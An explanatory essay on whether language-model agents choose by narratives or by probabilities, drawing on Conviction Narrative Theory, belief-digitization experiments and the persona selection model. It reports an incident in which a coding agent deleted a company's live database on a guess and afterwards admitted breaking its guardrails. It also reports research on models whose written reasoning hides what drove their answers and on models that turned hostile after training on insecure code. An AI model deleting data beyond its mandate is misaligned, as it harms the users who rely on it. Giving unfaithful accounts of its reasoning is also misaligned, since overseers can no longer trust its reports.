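# Do language-model agents act on narratives or on probabilities when stakes are uncertain?

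## Two ways to choose under uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how people and machines choose, and how they should choose, when they do not know what the outcome will be. Its standard method, developed in the 1940s and 1950s, is to list the possible outcomes, judge how likely and how good each one is, and take the option that does best on average. Some psychologists think people often use stories instead, finding one that makes sense of the situation when they cannot determine the probabilities and acting on what it leads them to expect. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make choices under uncertainty too, and they learned to write from a very large amount of human text, a good part of it stories. It is an open question which of these two ways of choosing theirs resembles, if either.

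One such choice made the news in April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the tool hit a problem and resolved it by deleting the company's database, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and an outage of more than 30 hours followed. In a written explanation quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the system attributed the deletion to an attempt to "fix" a credential mismatch, which is roughly a login key that doesn't fit what it is supposed to open. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the system also wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging, the test copy kept apart from the live system, and that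 it had not read the documentation of Railway, the firm hosting the data.

Just before the deletion, the system could delete the storage volume, ask its user, or look for a less destructive repair. Reading the documentation would have removed some of the uncertainty about what deletion would do, but not all of it, because the damage also depended on what else relied on that volume, whether a usable backup existed and what customers stood to lose. There was no obvious record of how often similar commands end badly in similar set-ups.

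### Beliefs, values and the burglar's sum

*Conviction Narrative Theory*, by Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, presents a theory of the same name, which holds that people choose by narratives when they lack usable probabilities. Anyone who has to choose faces two problems, which the paper calls mediation and combination. Mediation is turning raw evidence into beliefs in a form that can be used to decide. Combination is putting those beliefs together with what the chooser wants in order to select an action.

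Their example of the probabilistic solution is a burglar standing outside a house. He has various bits of evidence: how many police are about, how skilled he is, whether anyone seems to be at home. He boils all of it down to two numbers, a 0.2 probability of getting caught and a 0.8 probability of getting away with it. That deals with mediation. He then puts a value, or utility, on each outcome. Getting caught means prison, stigma and expense, say −8. Getting away means money and perhaps some guilt, say +3. The expected utility of the burglary is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

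0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = −1.6 + 2.4 = +0.8

If going home counts as zero, the burglary beats it, and he attempts it.

The calculation is easy, but its result depends heavily on the 0.2. If *p* is the probability of getting caught, the expected utility is 3 − 11*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 3/11, or about 0.27. A burglar who put his chance of capture at 0.3 would get −0.3 and decide against the burglary. The result is even more sensitive to the probability when one outcome is very bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the volume is worth +1 to PocketOS if only test data is lost and −1,000 if live data is lost too, and that stopping to ask is worth zero. Deletion is then the better choice only if the chance of losing live data is below 1 in 1,001. A system that calculated this way would need some reason to believe that the chance was, for instance, one in 5,000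 rather than one in 500, and it is hard to see where that reason would come from.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave the classic account of when such numbers are available. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, contrasted roulette with uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. About these matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." Later writers use the terms "radical uncertainty" or "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can list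 all the outcomes or justify probabilities for them.

Listing every possible outcome of a choice can be hard. Sometimes the outcome is something no one has thought of yet. Johnson and colleagues borrow an example from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020): before the wheel existed, nobody could have given the probability of its invention, because describing the event well enough to do so would have meant inventing the wheel. More often the outcomes are imaginable, but the chooser hasn't imagined them. In another of Johnson and colleagues' examples, the chief executive of a toaster company considers moving into blenders and sees three possibilities: the engineers fail, the engineers succeed but the marketing fails, or the whole plan works. She gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a regulator blocking the product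 or a competitor arriving first. The world may also change while the chooser is thinking, as when a virus mutates and its past record stops being a guide, or when other people make decisions of their own.

Values can be as hard to assign as probabilities. Someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer may find that neither looks better. For most people, a 1% pay rise for the clarinettist wouldn't settle the choice, as it should if the two careers were equally good. There may be no common scale for comparing them.

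A serious reply to this is that a chooser can always use a subjective probability, a number for how confident she feels. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Knight conceded that when a single case stands alone, his distinction makes no difference to conduct, because the person turns an opinion into a fraction and feels about it as she would about any other odds. He then qualified this, since few decisions stand wholly alone. Savage's theorem also starts from a list of possible states of the world, which is missing in the hard cases. So the reply shows that a chooser can produce a number under radical uncertainty, but it gives much less assurance that the number is reliable or that it affected the choice. Both doubts also apply to language models, which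 will usually give a probability for almost anything when asked.

### Two narratives about the same facts

The alternative to choosing by probabilities is choosing by narratives. Johnson and colleagues use "narrative" to mean a mental representation rather than a story someone tells. It is a structured account of agents and events that can carry four kinds of information: what causes what, what comes before what, what the situation resembles, and who or what is good or bad. People use narratives to explain the present and imagine the future. To keep the term from covering everything, Johnson and colleagues count a representation as a narrative only if it holds at least one of these kinds of information and could incorporate the others, which excludes bare probabilities and maps.

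Their simplest case is a widow who wakes to a noise in the night. Her evidence is the hour, the kind of sound and how long it lasted. If she thinks it is a burglar, she expects that she would lose her possessions by ignoring it and be attacked if she went downstairs unarmed, so she goes down with a baseball bat. If she thinks the same noise is the cat, she can go back to sleep.

*The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017) uses a study of 52 fund managers to set out an earlier version of the theory. One manager, Tristan Cooper, was looking at a construction company whose shares had dropped after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. The shares were cheap and would recover if the trouble was over, but he should stay away if it was still going on. Cooper visited the chief financial officer and found his explanation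 convincing. He reasoned that a single write-off of 60 million hardly mattered to a firm worth 2 billion euros, and bought the shares. Six months later the company revealed a second irregularity, of about 50 million. Cooper said that from "a strict mathematical standpoint" this did not matter either, but the price was down about 14% and he saw people he knew selling, so he sold too. The shares later recovered all their losses.

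The probabilities changed along with the story, so someone calculating carefully might also have sold. A second irregularity and a crowd of informed sellers are both evidence that the trouble is ongoing, which made the first story more likely to be wrong. Cooper's trades alone are consistent with acting on either a narrative or probabilities, but the account he gave in an interview after the event fits the narrative reading better.

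The credential mismatch in the PocketOS deletion can also be explained in two ways. A leftover piece of the test system could have gone wrong and be in the way, in which case clearing it out is routine cleanup. Or the mismatch could be a sign that the test and live systems share something they shouldn't, in which case the sensible thing is to stop and ask. A log showing only the error would fit either explanation.

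### Agents and their written reasoning

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It becomes an agent when other software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the text, so that the model can continue from there, often for many rounds. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Many agents write out intermediate steps before acting, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third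 side, works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. Later steps can draw on earlier ones because everything the model writes becomes part of its input.

### Three possible answers

One possibility is that agents act on narratives. Something in the situation or in the model's training makes one account of events seem to fit, and the agent acts on that account whatever the odds. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Its models were indifferent between options of equal expected value when the choices were presented in symbols, but showed strong framing effects when the choices were presented in geopolitical stories.

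Language-model agents may instead act on probabilities. The model would then hold something that works like a degree of belief, weigh it against the stakes, and choose differently when either changes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models managed uncertainty and calibrated risk well in experimental tasks, through processes fundamentally different from people's. This is limited evidence that models act on probabilities, because a rule of thumb that happens to suit a task can score as well as a calculation.

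An agent may also choose without relying on a story or on probabilities. The models in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) behaved as if guided by local priorities over visible attributes, which could mean little more than favouring whichever option looks better on one prominent feature. Or an agent might delete a volume because deletion tends to come next in text about broken test systems.

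The two can mix, most importantly when an agent uses a story to estimate a probability and then calculates correctly from it. If the agent assumes the volume is left over from testing, it may put the chance of harm at one in ten thousand, which makes deletion the right choice. Changing the story would then change the action, even though the agent would be acting on probabilities throughout. A change of story counts against the probabilistic answer only if the agent's choice changes while its own estimate of the odds stays the same.

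Reading what an agent writes may not show which answer is right, because a model can talk in stories without deciding by them. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network's computation resembled a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another experiment in their review, the prompt contained a hint giving the answer. Models usually followed the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The review also notes a warning that such tests can overstate the gap between what models write and how they reach their answers.

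A language model's final answer can sometimes be predicted before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question and tried to predict each answer from the network's internal activity just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, most of their predictors scored above 0.9. When they pushed the activity towards the wrong answer, the models often made up facts to support it; one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The predictors did worse on logic puzzles, scoring between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on those puzzles, so the steps apparently helped produce the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 larger models and found a similar split. Fewer than 18% of the written steps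 were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models, compared with 54% in Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics.

The reasoning a model writes can still change its answer, even when the model does not need that reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning of five models with misleading versions. On questions about historical anachronisms, where reasoning had improved accuracy least, all five models changed their answers more than half the time.

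The explanation that the PocketOS agent wrote after the deletion has most of the parts of a narrative: someone with a purpose, a sequence of events and harsh criticism of the culprit. It may be accurate, but the model wrote it in reply to a question, after the damage was known. A model that hadn't chosen its command for any purpose could have written the same explanation.

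## How people decide by explaining and imagining

Conviction Narrative Theory concerns how people use narratives to make decisions, not how they explain them afterward. According to Johnson and colleagues, a person facing radical uncertainty first settles on an explanation of what is going on. She then imagines what would follow from each available action if that explanation were true, and her emotional reaction to those imagined futures determines what she does. They call these steps explanation, simulation and affective evaluation. Through a fourth process, communication, people get much of the material for their narratives and spread the narratives they form.

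The widow compares the burglar and cat stories only while she is explaining the noise. Once she adopts the burglar story, she imagines the results of each action as if it were true, and stops considering what would happen if the noise were the cat. Someone calculating expected utility would include both possibilities until the end of the calculation. This is the clearest difference between the two ways of choosing, and psychologists can test it fairly directly.

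### Finding a story that fits

A Bayesian is someone who reasons by the rules of probability. They give each explanation a prior probability, which is how likely it was before the new evidence, and then adjust it according to how well the explanation predicts that evidence. Johnson and colleagues think people under radical uncertainty rely on rules of thumb instead. For example, people ask whether an explanation is simple rather than estimating its prior probability. Because simple explanations often account for less of the evidence, people also treat an explanation's complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well.

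Some of these rules are reasonable approximations of what a Bayesian would do, but others are harder to defend. People rate an explanation lower if it makes a prediction that nobody has checked, although an unchecked prediction is no evidence against it. They also tend to assume that good things cause good things and bad things cause bad things, so they expect inflation and unemployment to rise together, when one often rises as the other falls. People are mostly unaware that they are applying rules, and only notice that one explanation feels right.

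The classic evidence that explanations affect decisions comes from mock juries. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave people realistic trial evidence and asked them for a verdict and their reasons. As Johnson and colleagues recount, participants overwhelmingly defended their verdicts with causal stories about what the people in the case had intended and done, and those who reached different verdicts told very different stories. These stories could still have been justifications after the fact, so in a 1988 experiment Pennington and Hastie varied how easy it was to form a story. They presented each side's evidence either in the order the events had happened or scattered across the witnesses, as in a real trial. 78% of the mock jurors chose a guilty verdict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

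The order in which jurors hear evidence has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty, so a perfect Bayesian would have reached the same verdict with either order. But jurors who had to piece one side's case together from scattered testimony may have missed or forgotten parts of it, and they might then have reached a different verdict even if they weighed the rest sensibly. The experiment is good evidence that verdicts depend on how easily jurors can form a story from the testimony, but it leaves open whether they also used something like probabilities.

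Tuckett's interviews with the 52 money managers, in 2007 and 2011, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. One manager, responsible for a $35 billion portfolio, described a company that was having trouble with a main supplier and getting very bad press. His team "kicked the tyres", decided that things were less dire than other investors believed, and took a large stake. The shares rose more than 50% within weeks. After the team had sold, more bad news pushed the price down, and they bought again on the same reasoning. Independent coders analysed 165 accounts of buying decisions from the 2007 interviews. In 45% of them the manager had spotted something attractive through unusual ability or effort, in 39% the company or sector offered an exceptional opportunity, and in 27% there was some limit to how badly things could turn out.

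These figures are hard to interpret, because Tuckett asked for accounts of decisions, and it is difficult to give one without telling a story. Someone calculating expected utility would also care a great deal about how badly things could turn out. Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews cannot settle how people think. The interviews do establish that the managers had more information than they could use, about assets whose future value nobody could know. The theory is meant for these conditions.

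### Running the story forward

If people use the narratives they adopt to make predictions, their forecasts should depend on the kinds of information that narratives contain, even when that information should make no difference. Johnson and Tuckett tested this with share prices. Participants read about invented companies that had announced good or bad news before the latest price quotation. According to standard financial theory, the price already reflects public news, so old news should not change the forecast. With no news, participants expected the shares to rise by 4.3% over the next two weeks. After good news they expected a rise of 10.1%, and after bad news a fall of 5.9%.

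The difference between good-news and bad-news companies in participants' forecasts grew from 16 percentage points at two weeks to 22 at one year. Real share prices do drift a little in the direction of recent news, but they then return towards their usual trend. If participants had been relying on a sense of this pattern, the difference should have shrunk as they forecast further ahead. They seem instead to have sorted the companies into good and bad ones and expected each to keep performing that way.

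Other experiments in the same programme varied the cause of a price change, the timing of the news and the shape of past prices:

- Participants expected a price trend to continue more strongly when they had a reason for it, and most strongly when the reason lay inside the company, such as an ill-considered change of management. Even when the experimenters told them that a change was random, they still expected more of the same.
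- News about next quarter's earnings moved forecasts more than news about last quarter's. The predicted rise over a year was 17.5% in one case and 14.7% in the other.
- After five periods of steady movement in one direction, participants extended the line. When the price had the same start, end and average but had reversed along the way, many expected it to reverse again.

A probabilistic theory can explain nearly all of these findings. The experiments compared people's judgments with correct financial theory and found the errors one would expect from people using narratives. But someone with mistaken ideas about how markets work could make most of the same errors while reasoning in a perfectly Bayesian way. She would hear good news, raise her probabilities too far and report the result. Finding out whether people weigh probabilities at all requires a different kind of test.

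### Treating the likeliest story as certain

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, set out the test with a furry animal seen from a distance. It is 70% likely to be a rabbit and 30% likely to be a skunk. Suppose 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do. To find the chance that this animal will hop, a Bayesian takes a weighted average, multiplying the chance of hopping under each possibility by the probability of that possibility:

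0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.56 + 0.006 ≈ 0.57

Someone who digitizes rounds the rabbit up to certainty and the skunk down to nothing:

1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.8

The two answers differ, but the more useful difference is how they respond when the facts about skunks change. If half of all skunks hopped, the weighted average would rise to 0.71, while the digitized answer would stay at 0.8. An experimenter can therefore change only what the less likely possibility implies and see whether predictions change.

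Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found in 1994 that when people are unsure which category something belongs to, they base predictions about it on the most likely category and ignore the others. Their participants studied coloured shapes drawn by several children. Three of the five triangles were by a boy called Bob. Shown a new triangle, nearly everyone thought Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60% confidence. When they then guessed its colour, they used only the colours in Bob's drawings and ignored the 40% chance that another child had drawn it.

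Johnson, Merchant and Keil found the same thing with causes. In one of their problems, a lake has lost two species. One kind of snail could have caused both losses, or two other kinds could have caused one each. Participants estimated the chance that the lake would also have a bacteria problem. Most preferred the single-snail explanation throughout, and the two-snail alternative had little effect on their estimates. The average estimate was 51% when bacteria were only an occasional result under either explanation. It rose to 72% when the single snail usually brought bacteria, but was 49% when only the pair of snails usually did.

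A second experiment tested whether participants had ignored the two-snail explanation because they thought it too unlikely. A new group had to give each explanation a probability before making the prediction. Those who thought the single snail at least as likely gave the pair an average of 34%, but they still ignored it when predicting. Their estimates were 60% when bacteria were unlikely under either explanation and 59% when the pair would make them likely. Participants could do the calculation when they had all four numbers in front of them, so people seem able to take a weighted average but usually don't think to.

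People might think more carefully when money is involved. Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, moved the test to financial forecasts. In a typical problem, a foreign government is deciding whether to raise or cut public spending, with hints that it will raise it. Participants also learned how American shares were likely to react to each policy. In three of the four experiments, they judged the likelihood of each policy themselves. In the other, analysts put the chances at 70% and 30%. (The later review by Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett gives 75% and 25%.) The last column of the table shows what Johnson and Hill calculated participants would have answered if they had weighted both policies.

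| Forecast | Shares unlikely to rise under either policy | Likely to rise only under the likelier policy | Likely to rise only under the less likely policy | Weighted answer for the less likely policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the market rises | 28.8% | 73.0% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Chance that one company's shares rise | 30.1% | 75.6% | 32.3% | 40.3% |
| Change in a market index over three months | −0.21% | +2.86% | −0.32% | +0.59% |
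| Change in the index, with odds of 70% and 30% given | +0.33% | +3.57% | +0.37% | +1.75% |

The experiment with stated odds is the easiest to check. Making shares likely to rise under the policy with a 70% chance raised the average forecast by 3.24 percentage points. In proportion to the odds, the same change under the policy with a 30% chance should have raised it by about 1.4 points, but it raised it by only 0.04.

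This is also the strongest of the four results. If participants had been weighting both policies, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the experiments on single companies and on the index without stated odds, the corresponding figures were about 9% and 6%, which is only suggestive by the usual standards. Johnson and Hill also calculated that the data from each experiment were between 8.5 and 12 times more probable if the less likely policy had no effect than if it had some effect.

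When asked where an index will be in three months, a person might reasonably give the single most likely value, which depends mostly on the more likely policy. Johnson and Hill reply that this could explain the results only if every participant had read the question this way. If only half had, the other half's weighting of both policies would still have shown up in the average. The objection also does not apply to the experiments that asked for the probability of a rise, because the laws of probability require people to count both policies.

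In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil reported eight studies in which people treated uncertain information as simply true or false when they drew further conclusions from it. Murphy and Ross had found this earlier with different materials, but most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers working with online volunteers.

People do keep more than one possibility in mind when one of them is dangerous or involves a moral violation. Expertise may also help them do so, although investing experience made no difference in Johnson and Hill's experiments. The exception for danger complicates the widow example, because people don't round the chance of a burglar down to zero. In their reply to critics, *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett grant that her choice may suit a standard analysis. They also suggest that people sometimes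 adopt the most threatening future instead of the most likely one. That would still be a kind of digitization, because someone who always prepares for the burglar will behave the same way whether the chance is 25% or 5%, while someone weighing the odds would go back to sleep if the chance were low enough.

Digitizing does not remove all doubt. According to the same reply, participants in the 2020 studies whose predictions ignored the less likely hypothesis were still less confident when that hypothesis implied a different future. So a person may forecast as if certain but feel uneasy enough to hedge or keep looking for evidence. An experiment that recorded only the forecast would not detect that unease.

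### Reacting to what one imagines

In Conviction Narrative Theory, emotion turns beliefs into a choice, as utility did in the burglar's sum. People feel excited or anxious about futures they imagine, and they move towards the ones that excite them. Johnson and colleagues describe two ways this can work. By default, people react to an imagined event much as they would to a real one, according to things like how pleasant it is and how much control they would have. If a man pushes into a supermarket queue, for example, the person behind him gets angry and speaks up if the situation seems manageable, but may feel afraid and let it go if the man is big and looks mean. When people have a definite goal, they judge the imagined future against that goal instead. A couple considering divorce may think first about what would happen to their children, and consider money only if that does not settle the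 question.

Reacting in this way means people don't have to put everything on one scale, so the couple never needs to work out how many pounds a child's happiness is worth. Feelings can pull in several directions, and Johnson and colleagues say emotion also helps keep people committed to a plan once doubts set in. About 90% of the money managers told at least one story that made an investment exciting, and 88% told at least one in which they raised a worry and then dealt with it.

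The experimental evidence on emotion is more ambiguous than the evidence on digitization. In the share-price studies, more optimistic forecasts were associated with more positive feelings, which were associated with decisions to invest. People also play postcode lotteries partly because they expect to regret not playing, since someone who stays out can still learn that her postcode has won. But an economist can include regret in a utility calculation as a disutility, so evidence that feelings affect a choice doesn't show that they have replaced utilities.

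In a commentary published alongside the article by Johnson and colleagues, Karalyn Enz and Diana Tamir argue that imagining a future can affect a choice without involving emotion. In experiments they had not yet published, they offered people two snacks or two videos and had them imagine choosing one, picked at random. People then tended to choose the one they had imagined, even when they had liked both equally. Earlier research had found that imagining an event, such as catching a disease, makes it seem more likely. A probabilistic theory could explain the disease result, because the person's estimate of the odds has changed. The snack result is harder for such a theory to explain, because it is hard to see which probability would have changed.

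### Stories from other people

Most people borrow from others when they explain a pandemic or a recession. They pick up what Johnson and colleagues call narrative fragments, such as a memorable comparison or a simple idea about what causes what, and build their own narratives around them. A fragment spreads if people can remember it, want to repeat it and can see how to act on it. Johnson and colleagues argue that, over time, narratives that lead to successful actions should survive better, which would help explain how people cope when they have no probabilities to use. They admit that this isn't guaranteed, because a story can also spread by being catchy or by showing which side the person repeating it is on.

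People seem to remember stories better than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people either a statistic about many cases or a story about one, and measured their beliefs immediately and again a day later. After a day, the effect of the statistics on beliefs had faded by 73%, and the effect of the stories by only 32%. This suggests that stories could influence decisions without replacing probabilities, because a person could carefully weigh everything she remembers but remember mostly stories.

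Stories can also influence people more than statistics at the outset. Dolan and Henwood (2021), in *Five Steps Towards Avoiding Narrative Traps in Decision-Making*, cite a study in which some people read about a young woman who used sunbeds and developed skin cancer, while others read statistics on sunbeds and skin cancer. Those who read the story reported much stronger intentions to protect their skin, though the study didn't measure whether they did so.

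The evidence for whole economies is weaker still. Rickard Nyman, Tuckett and others measured the mood of Bank of England commentary, brokers' reports and Reuters news by subtracting the share of anxious words, such as "threatening" and "eroding", from the share of excited ones, such as "excited" and "ideal". Falls in this measure for Britain tended to come before falls in industrial production, employment and share prices, with effects lasting nearly 20 months. The mood of the news may have changed what people did, but it may also have reflected trouble that writers noticed before it appeared in official figures.

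### Is it probability underneath?

The journal that published the theory also published 27 commentaries on it and the reply from Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett. Nearly everyone agreed that narratives matter, but they disagreed about whether narratives are an alternative to probabilities or something that probabilities can describe.

Ford and Kay argue in *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023) that classical decision theory assumes so little about psychology that it need not conflict with the new theory. Savage's theorem, for example, does not describe what goes through people's minds. Johnson and colleagues accept this, but they object to economists and policymakers who treat the mathematics as a description of how people think. They quote Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which a person offends if the expected utility is higher than he could get by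 spending his time in other ways. After this concession, the new theory competes with claims that people have something like probabilities in their heads and use them, but not with the mathematics of choice.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, thinks probability theory can account for narratives. A person can be uncertain about the state of the world, about the numbers in her model of the world, or about which model is right. Friston treats radical uncertainty as the third kind, and adopting a narrative as finding the model that best accounts for the evidence. Johnson and colleagues reply that people need candidate models before they can choose among them, and that probability theory does not supply the candidates. They add that in an economy or a pandemic the right model may change while people are still learning it. But they think Friston's approach could work well for decisions under risk.

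It is easy to describe someone's choices in probabilistic terms. Abraham Wald and later statisticians proved that, under fairly broad conditions, any decision rule that no other rule outperforms in every situation is the best one for some set of prior beliefs. A theorist who is free to choose the priors can therefore make a great deal of behaviour look Bayesian. Such descriptions are useful for building models, but they reveal little about how the person reached the decision, which is what Johnson and colleagues want to explain.

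Solms argues that if one narrative convinces a person more than another, both presumably encode how probable things are, even if the person doesn't call it probability. Johnson and colleagues answer a similar argument from other commentators by asking the reader to picture two bags, one with many black marbles and one with only a few. Anyone can see which bag is more likely to yield a black marble without assigning a probability to either. It seems right that ranking two stories takes less than putting numbers on them, but a ranking is not enough to decide whether a small chance of disaster is worth taking.

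Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that Conviction Narrative Theory applies a double standard. Johnson and colleagues fault probability for failing on problems where nobody can list the possibilities, but they show narratives succeeding on problems where someone already has. In the widow example, the burglar and the cat are given from the start. Johnson and colleagues concede in their reply that the theory has no detailed account of where narratives come from, beyond saying that people take many of them from family and society and combine pieces of old ones. Greco also argues that if Conviction Narrative Theory may use rules of thumb, probabilistic theories may too, and Johnson and colleagues agree in principle. Greco seems right on both points. Coming up with the possibilities is difficult for everyone, and neither kind of theory explains how people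 do it.

### Stories made up afterwards

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, doubts that people rely much on narratives to reach a decision. In his commentary on Johnson and colleagues, he suggests that people may construct them in the moment to justify and persuade. If stories were the basic units of knowledge, contradictory ones should be hard to hold in mind, yet people hardly notice the contradictions. Many readers of *The Big Sleep* never realise that one murder goes unexplained, and its author, Raymond Chandler, did not know who had committed it. People also readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

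In their reply, Johnson and colleagues give up the strongest version of the idea. They say that narratives are not the basic units and that people build them from smaller pieces that may not fit together. For instance, people believe that wine brings sleep and that sleep brings dreams, without believing that wine brings dreams. But people can also store a narrative, return to it and revise it when things turn out badly. Ordinary beliefs also guide action. Someone who knows that bees sting keeps away from the hive because of that belief, rather than inventing it afterwards to explain her behavior. Even a story meant only as a justification can affect a choice if the person knows in advance that she will have to give one.

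Chater's objection is a serious problem for the interviews with money managers and the reasons jurors gave, because both came after the decision. It is a much smaller problem for the experiments on scrambled trial evidence and share-price forecasts, where the experimenters changed the material first and the judgments changed as a result. People in those experiments may also have tidied up their stories later.

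### A theory of too much

Ben Newell and Aba Szollosi ask whether Johnson and colleagues' theory is a theory of everything or of nothing. It covers causation, analogy, emotion, imagination and culture, but leaves the details of each to other theories. Newell and Szollosi would rather start from simpler things, such as how people represent numbers and frequencies. Johnson and colleagues compare their theory to a car, whose inventor did not need to invent the wheel or the carburettor because the achievement was in how the parts fitted together.

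The comparison is a little generous, since a car either runs or it doesn't. Johnson and colleagues doubt that any theory could predict a person's choice under radical uncertainty from her beliefs and values. They aim to explain decisions and don't promise to predict them. That may be all that anyone can do, but it makes the theory as a whole hard to refute. If the widow stays in bed, for example, a defender of the theory can conclude that she must have adopted the explanation involving the cat. The theory's parts are easier to test. Digitization is the best example, because it came with a definite prediction that a certain number would be zero.

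This result is also the hardest for a probabilistic theory to explain. The theory can allow that the jurors might have forgotten evidence, that the share-price forecasters might have held wrong beliefs about markets, and that people want to avoid regret. None of this explains why people who know that there is a 30% chance of something leave it out of their forecast. The averages in Johnson and Hill's experiments did not move, which means that nearly everyone was working from the likelier policy. If each person had saved effort by picking one possibility at random, in proportion to its probability, three in ten would have forecast from the 30% policy, and the group's average would have moved by about the right amount.

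The results would fit a shortcut in which people always keep only their best guess. Johnson and Hill think this shortcut may often be sensible, since real predictions involve long chains of inference and people may not be able to carry every possibility through them. A defender of probability could say that people use probabilities to pick the most likely explanation and then drop them to save work. In their reply to the commentaries, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett allowed that someone might produce a reconciliation along these lines, but said they had not yet seen anyone try.

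These experiments are good evidence that people often fail to take weighted averages, but much weaker evidence that they use stories instead. Bob's triangle involves no agents, no plot and nothing good or bad, yet people still digitized it. In the clearest of the financial experiments, the participants knew the odds, so they were facing risk, while Conviction Narrative Theory is about radical uncertainty. People may well digitize even more when they have no odds to ignore, but these experiments cannot show that.

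## Why a model trained on text might act on stories

People may leave unlikely possibilities out of their forecasts because keeping track of them takes effort. A language model could pick up a similar habit because its training begins with predicting text. This first stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which is then trained to follow instructions in a later stage called post-training.

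*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model must be able to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 well, and that it needs some representation of what the characters want and believe to continue a story well. In the paper's example, which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write, Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. A man in David's position might well do that, and a model can predict it without working out whether it was his best option.

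Base models also often write worse code than they can, because they were trained on both good and bad code, and good code is not always the most probable continuation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers delete the broken test volume in 70 of every 100 written accounts resembling the PocketOS case, and stop to ask in the other 30. A perfect predictor would assign a probability of 0.7 to the text going on to describe a deletion. That number is very weak evidence of whether deleting is safe. It would stay at 0.7 if the live data became ten times more valuable, unless the engineers in those accounts were more careful when more was at stake. So a predictor can learn people's sensitivity to odds and stakes, but only as far as their writing shows it.

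### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think that post-training leaves much of this arrangement in place. According to their persona selection model, a network learns during pre-training to simulate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

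Some of the evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code with no explanation, the models began expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. The difference is hard to explain by the code alone, but it makes sense if training changes the model's picture of who is writing. Someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who adds them on request is only following instructions.

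Other evidence comes from what models write about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning so that it mentioned hiding a secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips.

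There is also evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that controls much of the misbehaviour after bad training also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content in the activity of base models as accurately as in that of post-trained models, which suggests that post-training did not create that representation. However, according to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-training does give models an ability that base models lack, which is to recognise when they are producing text themselves.

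The persona selection model is a little too flexible. When an assistant miscounts the letters in a word or contradicts itself about 3 + 5, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limited ability to portray the character, as when a novelist gets a fact wrong. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but it leaves fewer results that could count against the theory.

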